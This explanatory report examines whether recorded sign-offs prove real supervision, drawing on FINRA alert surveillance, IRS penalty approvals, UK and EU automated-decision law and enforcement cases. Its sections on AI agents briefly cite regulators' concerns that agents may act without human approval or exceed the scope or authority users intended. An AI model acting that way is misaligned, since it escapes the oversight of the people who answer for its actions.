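# Judging whether recorded sign-offs show real supervision, from financial alerts to AI agent approvals

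## What a supervisory sign-off is and where AI agents now need one

A supervisory sign-off is a record that a named person reviewed something and accepted it. It can be initials on a printed report, a button click or a status code in a database. Brokerages and banks collect sign-offs in large numbers because their rules require them to supervise what staff and customers do and to keep evidence of it. Companies that use AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools) now collect them too, often as a click on an approval prompt before the agent goes ahead.

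An approval click looks the same whether the reviewer studied the item for ten minutes or never read it. Real supervision is review by someone who had the information, time, competence and authority to refuse, and who used them to decide. A nominal approval is a sign-off given without any examination that could have changed the decision. An organisation can later present either one as proof of supervision.

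### One alert, from trigger to examination

Suppose a brokerage customer buys a thinly traded share in several small orders two minutes before the US stock market closes. The price rises, and the higher price becomes the day's closing price. Doing this on purpose is a form of manipulation called marking the close. That night, the brokerage's surveillance software compares the day's orders with a set of thresholds, finds that this pattern crosses one, and creates an alert, which is an automatic flag that a transaction, message or action may need a person's attention. The customer may be innocent, so someone has to investigate.

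The alert joins a queue. The brokerage's written supervisory procedures should already say who opens it and what that person checks. In its annual oversight report for 2026, FINRA (2025), the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, noted that some firms' procedures named neither the steps for spotting manipulation nor the people responsible for them. If nobody opens the alert by the deadline, it joins the backlog of overdue, unreviewed items.

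Suppose an analyst opens the alert on Wednesday. She looks at the customer's other trades, checks whether the same thing happened last week, and searches for a related account that was selling while this one bought. Then she records a disposition, which states whether the alert was closed, escalated or reported. Closing it may take no more than a code and a line of explanation. An escalated alert goes to someone more senior, often a principal, who under US brokerage rules is a registered person qualified to supervise others. If the trading still looks wrong, the firm may have to file a suspicious activity report, a confidential report to the US Treasury's financial crime unit.

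The record of all this contains only an alert number, a code, a name, a time and perhaps a sentence. A year later, a FINRA examiner asks for the file, or an auditor does as part of the independent test that FINRA's anti-money-laundering rule requires most firms to arrange every calendar year. The analyst may have left by then. Either one has to work out from those few fields what she did on Wednesday.

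FINRA's findings on surveillance included late alert reviews, too few reviewers with too little training, and failures to document what reviewers found. Late or missing entries are visible in the file, but an understaffed firm's file can still be complete, because an analyst with four hundred alerts to review in one afternoon can give every alert a disposition code.

### FINRA and the standing of its findings

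FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a self-regulatory organisation, not a government agency. It operates under the federal securities laws and writes rules for its member brokerages, examines them and disciplines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees it. FINRA brought 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 the year before, according to a law firm's count in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026), and anti-money-laundering failures were among the top issues by total fines.

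Much of the public evidence about empty sign-offs comes from cases of this kind, mostly from settlements. In a settlement order, which is published, a firm accepts findings and a penalty, usually without admitting or denying the findings. FINRA's common form is the Letter of Acceptance, Waiver and Consent. RRBDLaw's *Enforcement Actions*, a securities lawyer's guide, explains that a firm that signs one also gives up its right to a hearing and to any appeal within FINRA, to the SEC or in the courts. So no panel has heard the witnesses or weighed the firm's side.

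In a contested case, FINRA's enforcement staff must prove their allegations to a hearing panel by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the allegations are more likely true than not. The staff do not always meet this standard, and in May 2020 a panel ruled that they had not proved that Shopoff Securities and two individuals sold securities fraudulently. If the firm had settled, a reader today might have a published finding of fraud and no way of knowing that the staff would have failed to prove it at a hearing.

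Eckert, a law professor, and Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, reviewed FINRA's enforcement program at its request. Their report, *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program* (2026), describes settlements as negotiated resolutions that often represent a compromise of disputed claims and do not amount to the opinion of an independent arbiter such as a judge. It also recommends that settlement letters give enough context for a reader to understand what happened, including the mitigating factors. This suggests that some letters now leave those factors out.

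The counts and dates in these settlements are more reliable than the legal conclusions. When FINRA finds that a firm left a given number of alerts unreviewed between two dates, the firm can check that against its own systems before it signs. According to FINRA's *Enhancing Enforcement* (2026), staff now also offer a meeting to go through their findings and the underlying evidence, and a firm has 30 days to answer proposed charges. Many older settlements predate those changes, but the firms could still have checked the counts and dates. A finding that a review was "unreasonable" is a legal characterisation, and lawyers negotiate the wording. Settlements are also a poor guide to how common a failure is, because they cover only the firms that FINRA investigated and chose to pursue.

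### The same alert in the hands of an agent

Suppose the brokerage now gives Tuesday's alert to an AI agent. This is close to current practice. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, lists six types of agent. One type is "trade and AML surveillance agents" (AML is anti-money-laundering), which monitor alerts or trading activity with varying amounts of human oversight.

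The agent retrieves the customer's trading history and account-opening documents and searches for related accounts. It drafts a paragraph explaining that the purchases fit the customer's usual pattern and proposes to close the alert. Closing an alert changes a record that regulators may ask for, so the firm has set the software to stop and display an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse the action before the agent takes it. The analyst clicks "allow". The agent closes the alert, and the log stores the action, her name and the time.

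The sign-off looks the same on paper as before, but the analyst used to gather the facts herself and now sees the facts that the agent retrieved. If the agent's search missed a related account, that account is missing from her screen as well. Her click both permits a piece of software to write to a database and disposes of a possible case of market manipulation. Someone who reads the log a year later cannot tell which of these she had in mind. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, a law firm's commentary, identifies a related problem as the main risk, which is that an automated system may perform steps that a registered person would have had to supervise, document or validate.

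The analyst can step in at four points, one of which is the prompt before the closing entry. They differ in what she can see and what she can still prevent by refusing.

A supervisor can sign off an AI agent's plan before it starts work. The plan lists the accounts the agent will search, how far back it will look and the conditions under which it will propose closing the alert. Refusing the plan causes almost no disruption because the agent has not yet acted. But the supervisor does not know what the search will find, and the agent may depart from the plan, so her approval will mean little later unless someone can compare the plan with the steps the agent took. Brokerages already have a similar rule that senior management must approve the firm's anti-money-laundering programme in writing. The managers approve a way of working and never see the individual alerts.

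She can sign off a single action, as in the example. This is the most specific kind of approval, since it covers one act that has not happened yet. But an agent may take dozens of actions on one alert, and if each one brings up a prompt, the firm has added a second queue to the one it wanted to clear. Each prompt also shows her only a fragment of the investigation. A request to search one more account looks harmless by itself, and probably is, but she can learn little from it about whether the investigation as a whole is any good.

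A finished piece of work is easier to judge. The agent completes the investigation and submits the whole file, or a draft suspicious activity report, and the analyst accepts or rejects it before it takes effect. She can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, but she cannot undo the steps the agent took along the way. If the agent copied customer data somewhere it should not have, the copy will still be there after she rejects the file.

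The supervisor can also review a log afterwards, the next morning or at the end of the month, in full or by sample. Work doesn't wait for her approval, so this arrangement can handle large volumes, but she can't stop an action by refusing it. She can only reopen the alert, correct the entry or narrow what the agent may do next time. Her sign-off on a log is therefore meaningful only if the log is complete and somebody acts on what she finds.

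Firms can combine these kinds of approval, and a sensible design for surveillance work probably would. Anyone judging the records first has to establish which kind each entry records. "Approved, J. Smith, 10:42" is much weaker evidence about a closed alert if Smith was approving the plan.

### FINRA's statements on AI agents

FINRA released its 2026 oversight report on December 9, 2025, and discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary. Three of the risks it named bear directly on sign-offs. Agents may act without human validation and approval, they may exceed the scope or authority the user intended, and their multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain. The last is a problem both for the person asked to approve an action and for the examiner who reviews the approval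 a year later. FINRA also listed mishandling of sensitive data, lack of specialist knowledge, badly designed reward functions (the signals that steer what a system optimises), and familiar generative AI problems such as invented facts, bias and threats to privacy.

FINRA mostly asked questions about how to address these. It said firms may wish to consider where to put a "human in the loop", how to track an agent's actions and decisions, how to monitor its access to systems and data, and how to restrict its behaviour. For generative AI in general, it also mentioned storing prompts and outputs, recording the model version used, and having people regularly check outputs for errors. It did not specify what the human in the loop should see or what record of their decision firms should keep.

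Ruppert's post followed on January 27, 2026, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). He repeated the risks and added what FINRA staff had heard from numerous member firms, which were moving from discussing agents to using them in early, practical ways. Besides the surveillance agents, Ruppert listed agents that converse with users, write and test software, detect fraud, automate business processes and execute trades. He gave no figures for how many firms use any of them, so the list doesn't show which uses are typical.

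The post and the oversight report both carry a disclaimer that they create no new legal or regulatory requirements and no new interpretations of existing ones. Existing duties still apply, above all the duty under FINRA's Rule 3110 to have a reasonably designed supervisory system. Law firms sometimes describe FINRA's expectations more strongly. Shumaker's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* tells clients that FINRA "now expects" procedures covering the full life cycle of AI tools, and recommends human validation with documented sign-offs and named supervisory owners. That may well be good advice, but a missing sign-off on an agent's action is not automatically a breach of anything FINRA wrote in the post or the report.

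At present, a principal must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it, with some exceptions. A retail communication is written material that goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), published on July 9, proposes to drop this blanket requirement and let firms decide by risk which categories need approval in advance. One reason is the speed and volume of AI-generated material. The change would move firms away from signing off each item and towards signing off a procedure and checking afterwards. A firm that stops approving everything beforehand would have to train its staff, document the training, and carry out surveillance and follow-up. Every firm would have to keep evidence that it had carried out its procedures and show it to FINRA on request. The notice is open for comment until September 11, 2026, and does not itself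 change the rules.

The notice also reports how often FINRA's staff found retail communications noncompliant. Firms must file certain retail communications with FINRA, whose staff review every one, and the rule requires a principal's approval before filing. Between 2023 and 2025, the staff found 10 per cent of the 172,898 communications filed after first use noncompliant. The share was 24 per cent among the 4,501 filed before first use, and about 69 per cent among the 1,295 of those that came from new members in their first year. If firms followed the rule, a qualified person had signed off nearly all of this material. The figures are therefore a good reason not to treat an approval as evidence that the approved material was sound. They don't show whether the principals read what they approved, because a careful reader can miss a defect or disagree with FINRA's staff about whether it is one.

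In *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Gupta, a model-risk practitioner writing in a personal capacity, argues that the debate should be about whether a firm can demonstrate control over the system, not about whether to use advance approval or risk-based supervision. He has a point, but a firm needs records to demonstrate control, and someone still has to sign them.

Suppose two analysts each receive the Tuesday alert. One spends twenty minutes on it, finds no related account and closes it, while the other closes it unread. The customer was innocent, so both decisions are correct, and both files hold a code, a name and a time. Which other records, if the firm had kept them, would differ between the two analysts?

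## Deciding what the sign-off has to prove

Whether the difference between the two analysts matters depends on the rule that required the sign-off. If the rule only requires an authorised person to approve in writing, both files pass. If it requires that person to have taken a real part in the decision, the file approved unread fails. An assessor who pulls logs before establishing what the rule requires may spend time proving unnecessary facts, or accept initials as enough when the law required real participation.

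### Tax penalties, where a signature is enough

US tax law has a very formal sign-off rule. Section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code, which Congress enacted in 1998, bars the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from assessing most penalties unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who determined the penalty "personally approved (in writing)" that determination. According to *Treasury Finalizes Controversial Regulations on IRS Penalty Oversight but Debate Continues*, a commentary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the rule is meant to stop the IRS from using penalties as a negotiation tool. The threat of a penalty can push a taxpayer into settling, and requiring a supervisor's agreement is a check on that.

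Taxpayers have argued several times that a supervisor who signs without thinking has not approved anything. The argument failed again in the U.S. Tax Court's *Computer Sciences Corporation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025). The IRS had disallowed the company's claimed capital loss of $651.2 million and added a penalty of about $45.6 million. The examining agent sent his supervisor a draft on March 22, 2017, and the supervisor signed it digitally the same day. Over the next two months, the supervisor approved the penalty three more times, on a worksheet, on a summary sheet and in the letter formally notifying the company.

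The company accepted that the signatures were genuine and on time, but objected to the worksheet, which it called a "check-the-box exercise". The agent had to record on the worksheet whether the company had attached one of two disclosure forms to its return. He correctly answered no, which meant he was supposed to skip the question of whether the company had a reasonable basis for its tax position. But the company had disclosed the transaction on a third form. The company argued that the supervisor could not have carried out a "meaningful review", because the layout of the worksheet he signed left out the company's main defence.

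The court held that none of this mattered, because a manager's signature on the approval form is enough to satisfy the statute, however little time or effort he gave it. The same court had declined in *Belair Woods* (2020) to make the IRS demonstrate "the depth or comprehensiveness of the supervisor's review", and in *Patel* (2020) it had called such inquiries immaterial.

The Treasury took a similar approach in its December 2024 regulations, the IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024). Any writing that a supervisor makes to signify assent counts as approval, even without a signature or set wording. Commenters had asked for electronic signatures with a software-generated timestamp. Mondaq's *Final Regulations Issued on Penalty Supervisory Approval* connects this request with worries about backdating in an earlier case. The IRS conceded that timestamps may be good practice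 but refused to require them. It also cited a 2008 appeal ruling that had accepted a rubber stamp. In one of the worked examples, the approval is valid even though the taxpayer agreed to the penalty and signed the report before the supervisor approved anything.

A good argument for this reading is that a judge can usually decide the point without a trial, by checking whether the file contains a timely writing by the right person. If depth of review counted, many penalty disputes would require managers to testify about what they were thinking years earlier. The IRS also argues that each extra formality gives taxpayers who deserve a penalty another way to escape it.

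Computer Sciences could also contest the penalty before the IRS's independent appeals office, and the Tax Court would then decide for itself whether it was due. The court left the reasonable-basis defence open for trial. The supervisor's signature therefore never had to show that the penalty was right. But once an analyst closes a surveillance alert, nobody considers it again unless an auditor or examiner happens to pick it out, which is a good reason not to apply the tax standard to alerts. The standard has critics even for penalties, and Latham & Watkins describe the regulations as requiring "only last-minute supervisory sign-off". A manager who signs whatever arrives does little to restrain a subordinate who is bargaining with penalties, although the IRS answers that no court has ever found an employee doing so.

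Two details of the case are useful well outside tax. Several appeal courts have held that the supervisor must approve while still free to refuse, and the Tax Court agreed that a later approval would be meaningless. So even the most formal of these rules requires that the supervisor be able to refuse. The court also held, as a fallback, that if the law did require reasoned decision-making, the examination file showed it. The supervisor's handwritten notes in that file, from a meeting where the company argued against the penalty, are much better evidence of thought than a fourth signature would be.

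### Brokerage reviews under Rule 3110

A brokerage must meet a more demanding standard. Its main supervision rule, FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, requires in paragraph (b)(2) that a firm have procedures for a registered principal to review all transactions in its securities business, with the review "evidenced in writing". Read literally, this would require principals at a large firm to review millions of trades.

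Under supplementary paragraph .05, a firm need not review each transaction in detail if it has a reasonably designed, risk-based system that lets it focus on the areas with the greatest numbers and risks of violation. (FINRA's July 2026 proposal would take a similar approach to approving retail communications.) FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014), which introduced the consolidated rule, explains that when software selects the trades for review, a principal must review the software's parameters and document that review. The principal is also responsible if poor criteria mean the system is not reasonably designed.

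For most trades, then, the only human sign-off is on the settings. If someone had set Tuesday's threshold a little higher, the small orders before the close would have raised no alert, and the analysts would have had nothing to sign. A reviewer would need to examine the record of the principal's approval of the threshold.

Paragraph .07 deals with written correspondence and internal messages, and it is the most exact statement in the rule of what evidence of a review must contain. The record must identify

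- the reviewer
- the communication reviewed
- the date of the review
- the actions the firm took on any significant regulatory issues that the review identified.

FINRA then adds a sentence with no counterpart in the tax cases: "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review."

Suppose a broker emails a client that a certain bond "can't lose money", the kind of promise a reviewer is there to catch. The reviewer opens the email and two seconds later clicks "reviewed, no issues". The log now holds her name, the message number and the date. The fourth required item applies only if she identified a significant issue, so she has nothing to enter. Her record meets the requirements, but she let the promise through and broke the rule against merely opening a message. Nobody could tell this from the four items, because a colleague who read an innocent email with great care would leave the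 same entry. The items include the date of the review but not its duration. Rule 3110.04 does mention tracking time, but for staff watching compliance webcasts.

A "reviewed" entry may not mean that a person read the message. According to the 2014 notice, when surveillance software screens messages and does not select them for further review, the firm can satisfy .07 if the software keeps an electronic record that it reviewed them. This is reasonable given the volume of messages, but an assessor who finds 50,000 reviewed messages in a month needs to know how many a person opened.

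Paragraph .08 allows a supervisor to delegate parts of message review, even to people who are not registered. The supervisor remains ultimately responsible, must take reasonable steps to see that the delegates do the work properly, and should keep enough evidence to demonstrate overall control. So when an unregistered analyst reviews messages for a principal, the records should cover both people's work. The analyst's entry is evidence about the review of one message. Showing the principal's overall control would take other evidence, such as a sample she re-read or an instruction she changed after finding mistakes.

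An AI agent is not a person, so .08 does not strictly describe it, but FINRA took much the same position on automated tools in the 2014 notice, which said that a supervisor who uses one is exercising supervision directly and is responsible for it. Similarly, Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, reported a warning from the UK's data protection regulator that companies stay responsible for personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously.

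### Meaningful involvement under data protection law

In European data protection law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people by limiting when an organisation may let software alone make decisions that have legal or comparably serious effects on them, such as refusing a loan. If any human click took a decision outside the article, a company could avoid the limit by paying someone to click. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 therefore require the human involvement to be meaningful. As Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining automated decision-making*, a reviewer who rubber-stamps every score does not take the decision out of Article 22.

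Under the European and British guidance that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) summarised in 2019, reviewers must weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, must have the "authority and competence" to go against it, and should not "routinely" apply it. The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, which Rijo also describes. It held that a credit score that one company produces can itself be the automated decision if the bank that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The ruling was about credit scores, but if analysts adopt an AI agent's proposals almost every time, a court could plausibly reason that the proposals were the decisions.

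Ride-hailing drivers tested the requirement in the Netherlands, in cases against Uber and a competitor, Ola, that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided on April 4, 2023. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said that employees on a specialist team had made those decisions. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court ruled against Uber on this point because the company had not shown what the employees contributed or what qualifications and knowledge they had. The court regarded their part as little more than symbolic. In the Ola case, it treated the company's fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles as part of automated decision-making about drivers.

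The Dutch regulator later reached a similar conclusion about a larger group. On August 21, 2026, it announced a fine of €825 million against Uber for using automated systems to deactivate drivers without properly informing them or providing adequate human review, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022. Uber says it will appeal, so the finding may be overturned.

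Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This change took effect on February 5, 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can also settle the question for particular kinds of case by regulation.

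The detail is in the regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making. The reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and should take the relevant data into account. These requirements apply to every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person.

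The British standard and FINRA's differ on sampling. Suppose a brokerage reviews one in twenty of an AI agent's decisions. If the agent is closing alerts, that may be a good risk-based system under Rule 3110. If it is freezing customers' accounts in Britain, software alone has made a possibly significant decision about the other nineteen customers. The ICO gives a frozen bank account as an example of a decision that can be significant.

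The ICO also gives a case study of an empty review in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment. It examined employers who used software to score job applicants. Most believed that the software only supported decisions, because a manager looked at a dashboard and selected the candidates. In the case study, the tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but he concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejections rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated. A successful candidate in the same process may well have had a proper human review.

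This makes it awkward to certify a process as a whole. The manager had the training, the authority and access to every candidate's answers, but he used them for only some candidates. An assessor could not have learned which ones from his employer's written procedure.

An employer in that position doesn't have to restore human review before each decision. UK law generally allows solely automated decisions, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved, if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, contest it and have a human review it. An employer with only nominal approval can end up without real review before the decision, and without these safeguards afterwards because it believed it had a reviewer. Under US tax law, by contrast, a penalty that an IRS program calculates and proposes by itself needs no supervisory approval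 until the taxpayer challenges it and an employee considers the challenge.

The ICO tells organisations to record how the human was involved, which takes more than a name and a date. It is less helpful on what would count as proof. In its example of adequate involvement, an HR manager issues a warning for lateness after reviewing the clocking-in data. The review is a given in that example, but an assessor has to establish whether it happened.

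The guidance is not final either. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on November 13, listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is to follow, and courts will have to take it into account in relevant proceedings, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO's call for evidence on AI agents, which covered logging, closed on November 20 and will inform that code, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

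The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to over-relying on that output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Both articles concern what a reviewer is equipped to do, so a firm could comply fully with them even if its reviewer approves everything without checking it.

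These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses that the Act lists and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Anyone relying on either article should check the date in the current consolidated text. They should also check whether the system is high-risk, which is far from obvious for software that looks for market manipulation.

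### A test in five parts

Taken together, these rules support a test with five parts.

| Part | What an assessor has to establish | Nearest support in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The reviewer had the facts on which the decision turned | ICO: take the relevant data and factors into account |
| Time | The reviewer had long enough for this item, given everything else in the queue | FINRA: "capacity and time", for a principal with several offices |
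| Competence | The reviewer could recognise a problem of this kind | FINRA: qualified by experience or training |
| Authority | The reviewer could refuse, and the refusal would hold | ICO: discretion and authority to alter the decision |
| A decision that could have gone the other way | Refusal was still possible, and different facts would have led to it | U.S. Tax Court: approval before discretion ends; ICO: actual impact on the outcome |

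Time has the weakest legal support. It is missing from the ICO's criteria, the Tax Court refuses to consider it, and FINRA's phrase is about a manager spread across several offices. But it belongs in the test because the other parts depend on it. The employers in the recruitment study could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying on the scores when they had many applications to review.

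The last part is the hardest to establish. The reviewer must have signed before the agent acted, since a later signature can't have prevented anything, and must have been willing to refuse the item if it had been bad. Dates can show the first, but the second is about something that did not happen. The first four parts don't establish it, because a well-trained principal with full authority, the whole file and enough time can still click without reading.

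No single law contains this test. It is stricter than the tax rule, and a firm may fail it on some items without breaking Rule 3110. An assessor should therefore write separate findings on whether the record meets the rule that applied and whether it shows real supervision. Combining them is unfair to a firm that did what its regulator required, and it lets a complete set of initials pass as proof of real supervision.

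A principal who has handled end-of-day alerts for fifteen years gets one on an index fund she knows well. The fund has bought heavily just before the close, which looks like marking the close. But the index changes its membership today, and a fund that tracks an index has to trade near the closing price to match it. The screen shows the fund's name, the date, and the size of the order next to the size the index change required. She rightly closes the alert in three seconds.

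She passes if different facts would have made her stop. The three facts she needs are on one screen, and three seconds is long enough to read them if she already knows what they mean. If she would have noticed an order twice the expected size and kept the alert open, her approval reflects real supervision, and a rule that voided every approval under ten seconds would wrongly reject it. If she would have clicked anyway, her approval was nominal, even though it was correct. A correct approval is weak evidence of supervision because, if 98 alerts in 100 are innocent, someone who closes them all unread will be right 98 times.

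Her experience can't make up for facts missing from the screen, either. If an AI agent prepared the display and missed a related account that was selling into the fund's purchases, she would close the alert just as quickly and confidently. The sign-off would then fail on information, through no fault of hers.

If her judgement on these alerts depends on only three facts, the firm could write them into the surveillance software and stop raising the alert. Rule 3110.05 allows this, provided the system as a whole is reasonably designed. A principal would have to review the new parameters and document that review, which might take an afternoon. An assessor could then examine one substantial sign-off instead of several hundred three-second ones.

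## Comparing the alerts raised with the alerts reviewed

The easiest way to check a large set of sign-offs is to compare totals, without opening any of them. An assessor checks whether the number of alerts the surveillance software raised over a period matches the number the firm handled. She then divides the reviewers' working hours by the number of alerts they handled to get the average time available for each.

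### The two calculations

Suppose the brokerage from the earlier example starts March with 300 open alerts, and its software raises 2,000 more during the month. Analysts close 1,700 and escalate 40. The reconciliation is

opening backlog + alerts raised = closed + escalated + still open

so 560 alerts should still be open on March 31. If the firm's case system lists only 410, then 150 alerts have left the queue without a disposition. There may be a harmless explanation, such as software that merges duplicates, but somebody at the firm should be able to give it. The escalated alerts have moved to a second queue, where the assessor can repeat the calculation.

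The number of alerts raised should come from the surveillance software itself, because the case system has no record of alerts that never reached it. A firm with many alerts and few suspicious activity reports has not necessarily ignored any alerts, because one report can cover many transactions. NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2025), a settlement between New York's financial regulator and Block, the payments company that runs Cash App, describes one report that covered 91 people, 16,811 accounts and 19,518 transactions.

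For the second calculation, suppose two analysts handled the March alerts and worked eight hours on each of 21 business days. They had 336 hours for 1,740 alerts, or just under twelve minutes each. That is the most they could have spent on average, because it assumes they attended no meetings and took no days off. If the maximum is too short for the work, many alerts can't have had a proper review, even if the entries record one. A generous maximum doesn't prove that the alerts were reviewed properly, because the analysts may have spent the time on something else.

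The assessor can also avoid averages. If a proper investigation takes twenty minutes, as it did for the careful analyst with the Tuesday alert, 336 hours are enough for 1,008 investigations. At least 732 of the March alerts therefore got less than twenty minutes. This doesn't show that those alerts needed more time, and a firm may have good reasons for giving them less.

### Velocity Clearing

The case against Velocity Clearing, a New Jersey brokerage, shows how much these calculations can reveal. In September 2025 the firm agreed to pay $1 million to FINRA and a dozen exchanges, accept a censure and hire an independent consultant. It neither admitted nor denied the findings, which appear in Cboe BYX Exchange's *Disciplinary Decision* (2025).

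Between December 2019 and June 2023, Velocity's surveillance software raised nearly 150,000 alerts about possible manipulation by its customers. More than 100,000 of these were for cross trades or spoofing. In a cross trade, a buy order and a sell order in the same share are matched against each other. Spoofing means misleading other traders by placing orders that one intends to cancel. Other alerts were for layering, a kind of spoofing with orders at several prices, and wash trading, where the same person is effectively both buyer and seller.

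Velocity closed more than 147,000 of these alerts without investigating the trading or looking for patterns in a customer's behaviour over time. It closed about a third of them on the day they opened. Its compliance staff often closed hundreds or thousands in a day, and nobody supervised the closures afterwards.

Velocity's written procedures assigned alert reviews to the compliance department but didn't explain what to consider, how to weigh a customer's explanation, or how to document a disposition. They also didn't cover when to send an alert to a principal or whether repeated alerts for one customer mattered. The department received no training on reviewing alerts.

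The period contains about 900 business days, so 147,000 closures come to about 163 a day. One full-time reviewer who did nothing else for eight hours a day would have had just under three minutes per alert, and three reviewers would have had nearly nine. These staffing levels are only benchmarks, and an assessor inside the firm would use the actual rosters. According to *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine*, a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, one person with other duties handled the alerts for part of the period, and Velocity later added staff, though FINRA still considered them too few.

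Even nine minutes would be an average over quiet and busy days. On a day with 1,000 closures, three reviewers would have had less than 90 seconds for each alert, hardly enough to look up what the customer did last week, let alone search for a related account on the other side of the trade. The same-day closures are weaker evidence, because a diligent analyst may well open an alert in the morning and close it properly by lunch.

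Velocity's software could also look for prearranged trading, in which a buyer and seller secretly agree on a trade before sending their orders to the market. The firm left this check off for three years, even after other brokerages had asked about possible prearranged trading by more than 40 of its customers. It turned the check on in December 2022. By the end of February the software had raised more than 10,000 of these alerts, and Velocity never reviewed any of them.

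These 10,000 alerts are hard to reconcile with the totals. If the software raised fewer than 150,000 alerts and Velocity closed more than 147,000, fewer than 3,000 can have remained open. Either the firm closed most of the prearranged-trading alerts without reviewing them, or the exchange counted them separately. Both explanations are consistent with the order, but an assessor with access to the system could find out which is correct by listing the alerts by type and status.

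### Fifteen million more alerts

In July 2023 Velocity replaced its surveillance software. Since then, according to the order, the new system had raised about 15.2 million alerts.

If that count runs up to the order's effective date in September 2025, it covers about 550 business days and averages more than 27,000 alerts a day. One full-time reviewer would have had about a second for each. If the count stops in early 2025, it covers only about 420 business days, and the reviewer would have had less than a second per alert. Velocity would have needed between 170 and 230 full-time reviewers to spend three minutes on every alert.

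Cboe BYX Exchange found that Velocity closed nearly all of these alerts without any investigation or action, and that over 5.2 million remained unreviewed as of early 2025. These findings are hard to reconcile. If the 5.2 million unreviewed alerts were still open, Velocity had closed at most 10 million of the 15.2 million, or about two-thirds.

The dates may explain the difference, since Velocity could have closed most of the 5.2 million alerts between early 2025 and September. Or the exchange may have meant nearly all of the alerts the firm dealt with. "Unreviewed" may also include alerts the firm had already closed, but then the number would probably be far higher than 5.2 million.

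On any of these readings, more than 5 million alerts had received no review by early 2025, and Velocity had investigated few of the others. The order doesn't support a precise closure rate or an estimate of how many alerts are open now, and it doesn't establish how the staff closed so many. Given the volume, they probably closed them in bulk, in which case one click may account for thousands of sign-offs. An assessor should ask for the number of closing actions as well as the number of closed alerts.

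### A steady overload at CommunityBank of Texas

A constant excess of work doesn't stand out in a log the way a day with thousands of closures does. CommunityBank of Texas, a mid-sized bank, had three analysts reviewing its money-laundering alerts, and each had to review an average of 100 a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 4.8 minutes per alert, including the time to read the supporting documents.

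The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, found that this volume led to inadequate reviews. The bank admitted to major shortcomings in December 2021 and received an $8 million penalty, according to Money Laundering News, a blog by the law firm Ballard Spahr. The admission makes these findings firmer than those in most FINRA settlements.

The bank's process was sound as designed. Software raised the alerts, analysts reviewed them, and a committee investigated the ones they escalated. One customer, a used-car dealer the bank had classed as high-risk, set off alerts on hundreds of transactions. Staff flagged only some of these transactions as suspicious, and closed some investigations after bank officers who worked with the customer offered implausible explanations. The bank filed a single suspicious activity report on the dealer, who later pleaded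 guilty to money laundering and tax evasion connected with an illegal gambling business.

Outside examiners rated the bank's anti-money-laundering programme satisfactory or strong through 2019, including the years of the overload. Ballard Spahr's lawyers find this troubling, and presume that the examiners came from the bank's primary regulator, which also penalised the bank. A favourable rating is no substitute for dividing the number of alerts by the number of analysts, which would have given about the same answer in any of those years.

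### Backlogs that stay open

A backlog is the easiest failure to prove because the firm's own system lists the alerts that nobody reviewed by the deadline, and those alerts have no sign-offs to interpret.

Block's backlog grew from about 18,000 unprocessed alerts in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020, according to the New York order. The regulator attributed the increase partly to Block's failure to predict how Cash App's growth would affect its staffing needs, and partly to new monitoring tools that raised more alerts. Block settled for $40 million, as reported in Axios' *Block settles with New York for $40 million over compliance failures* (2025).

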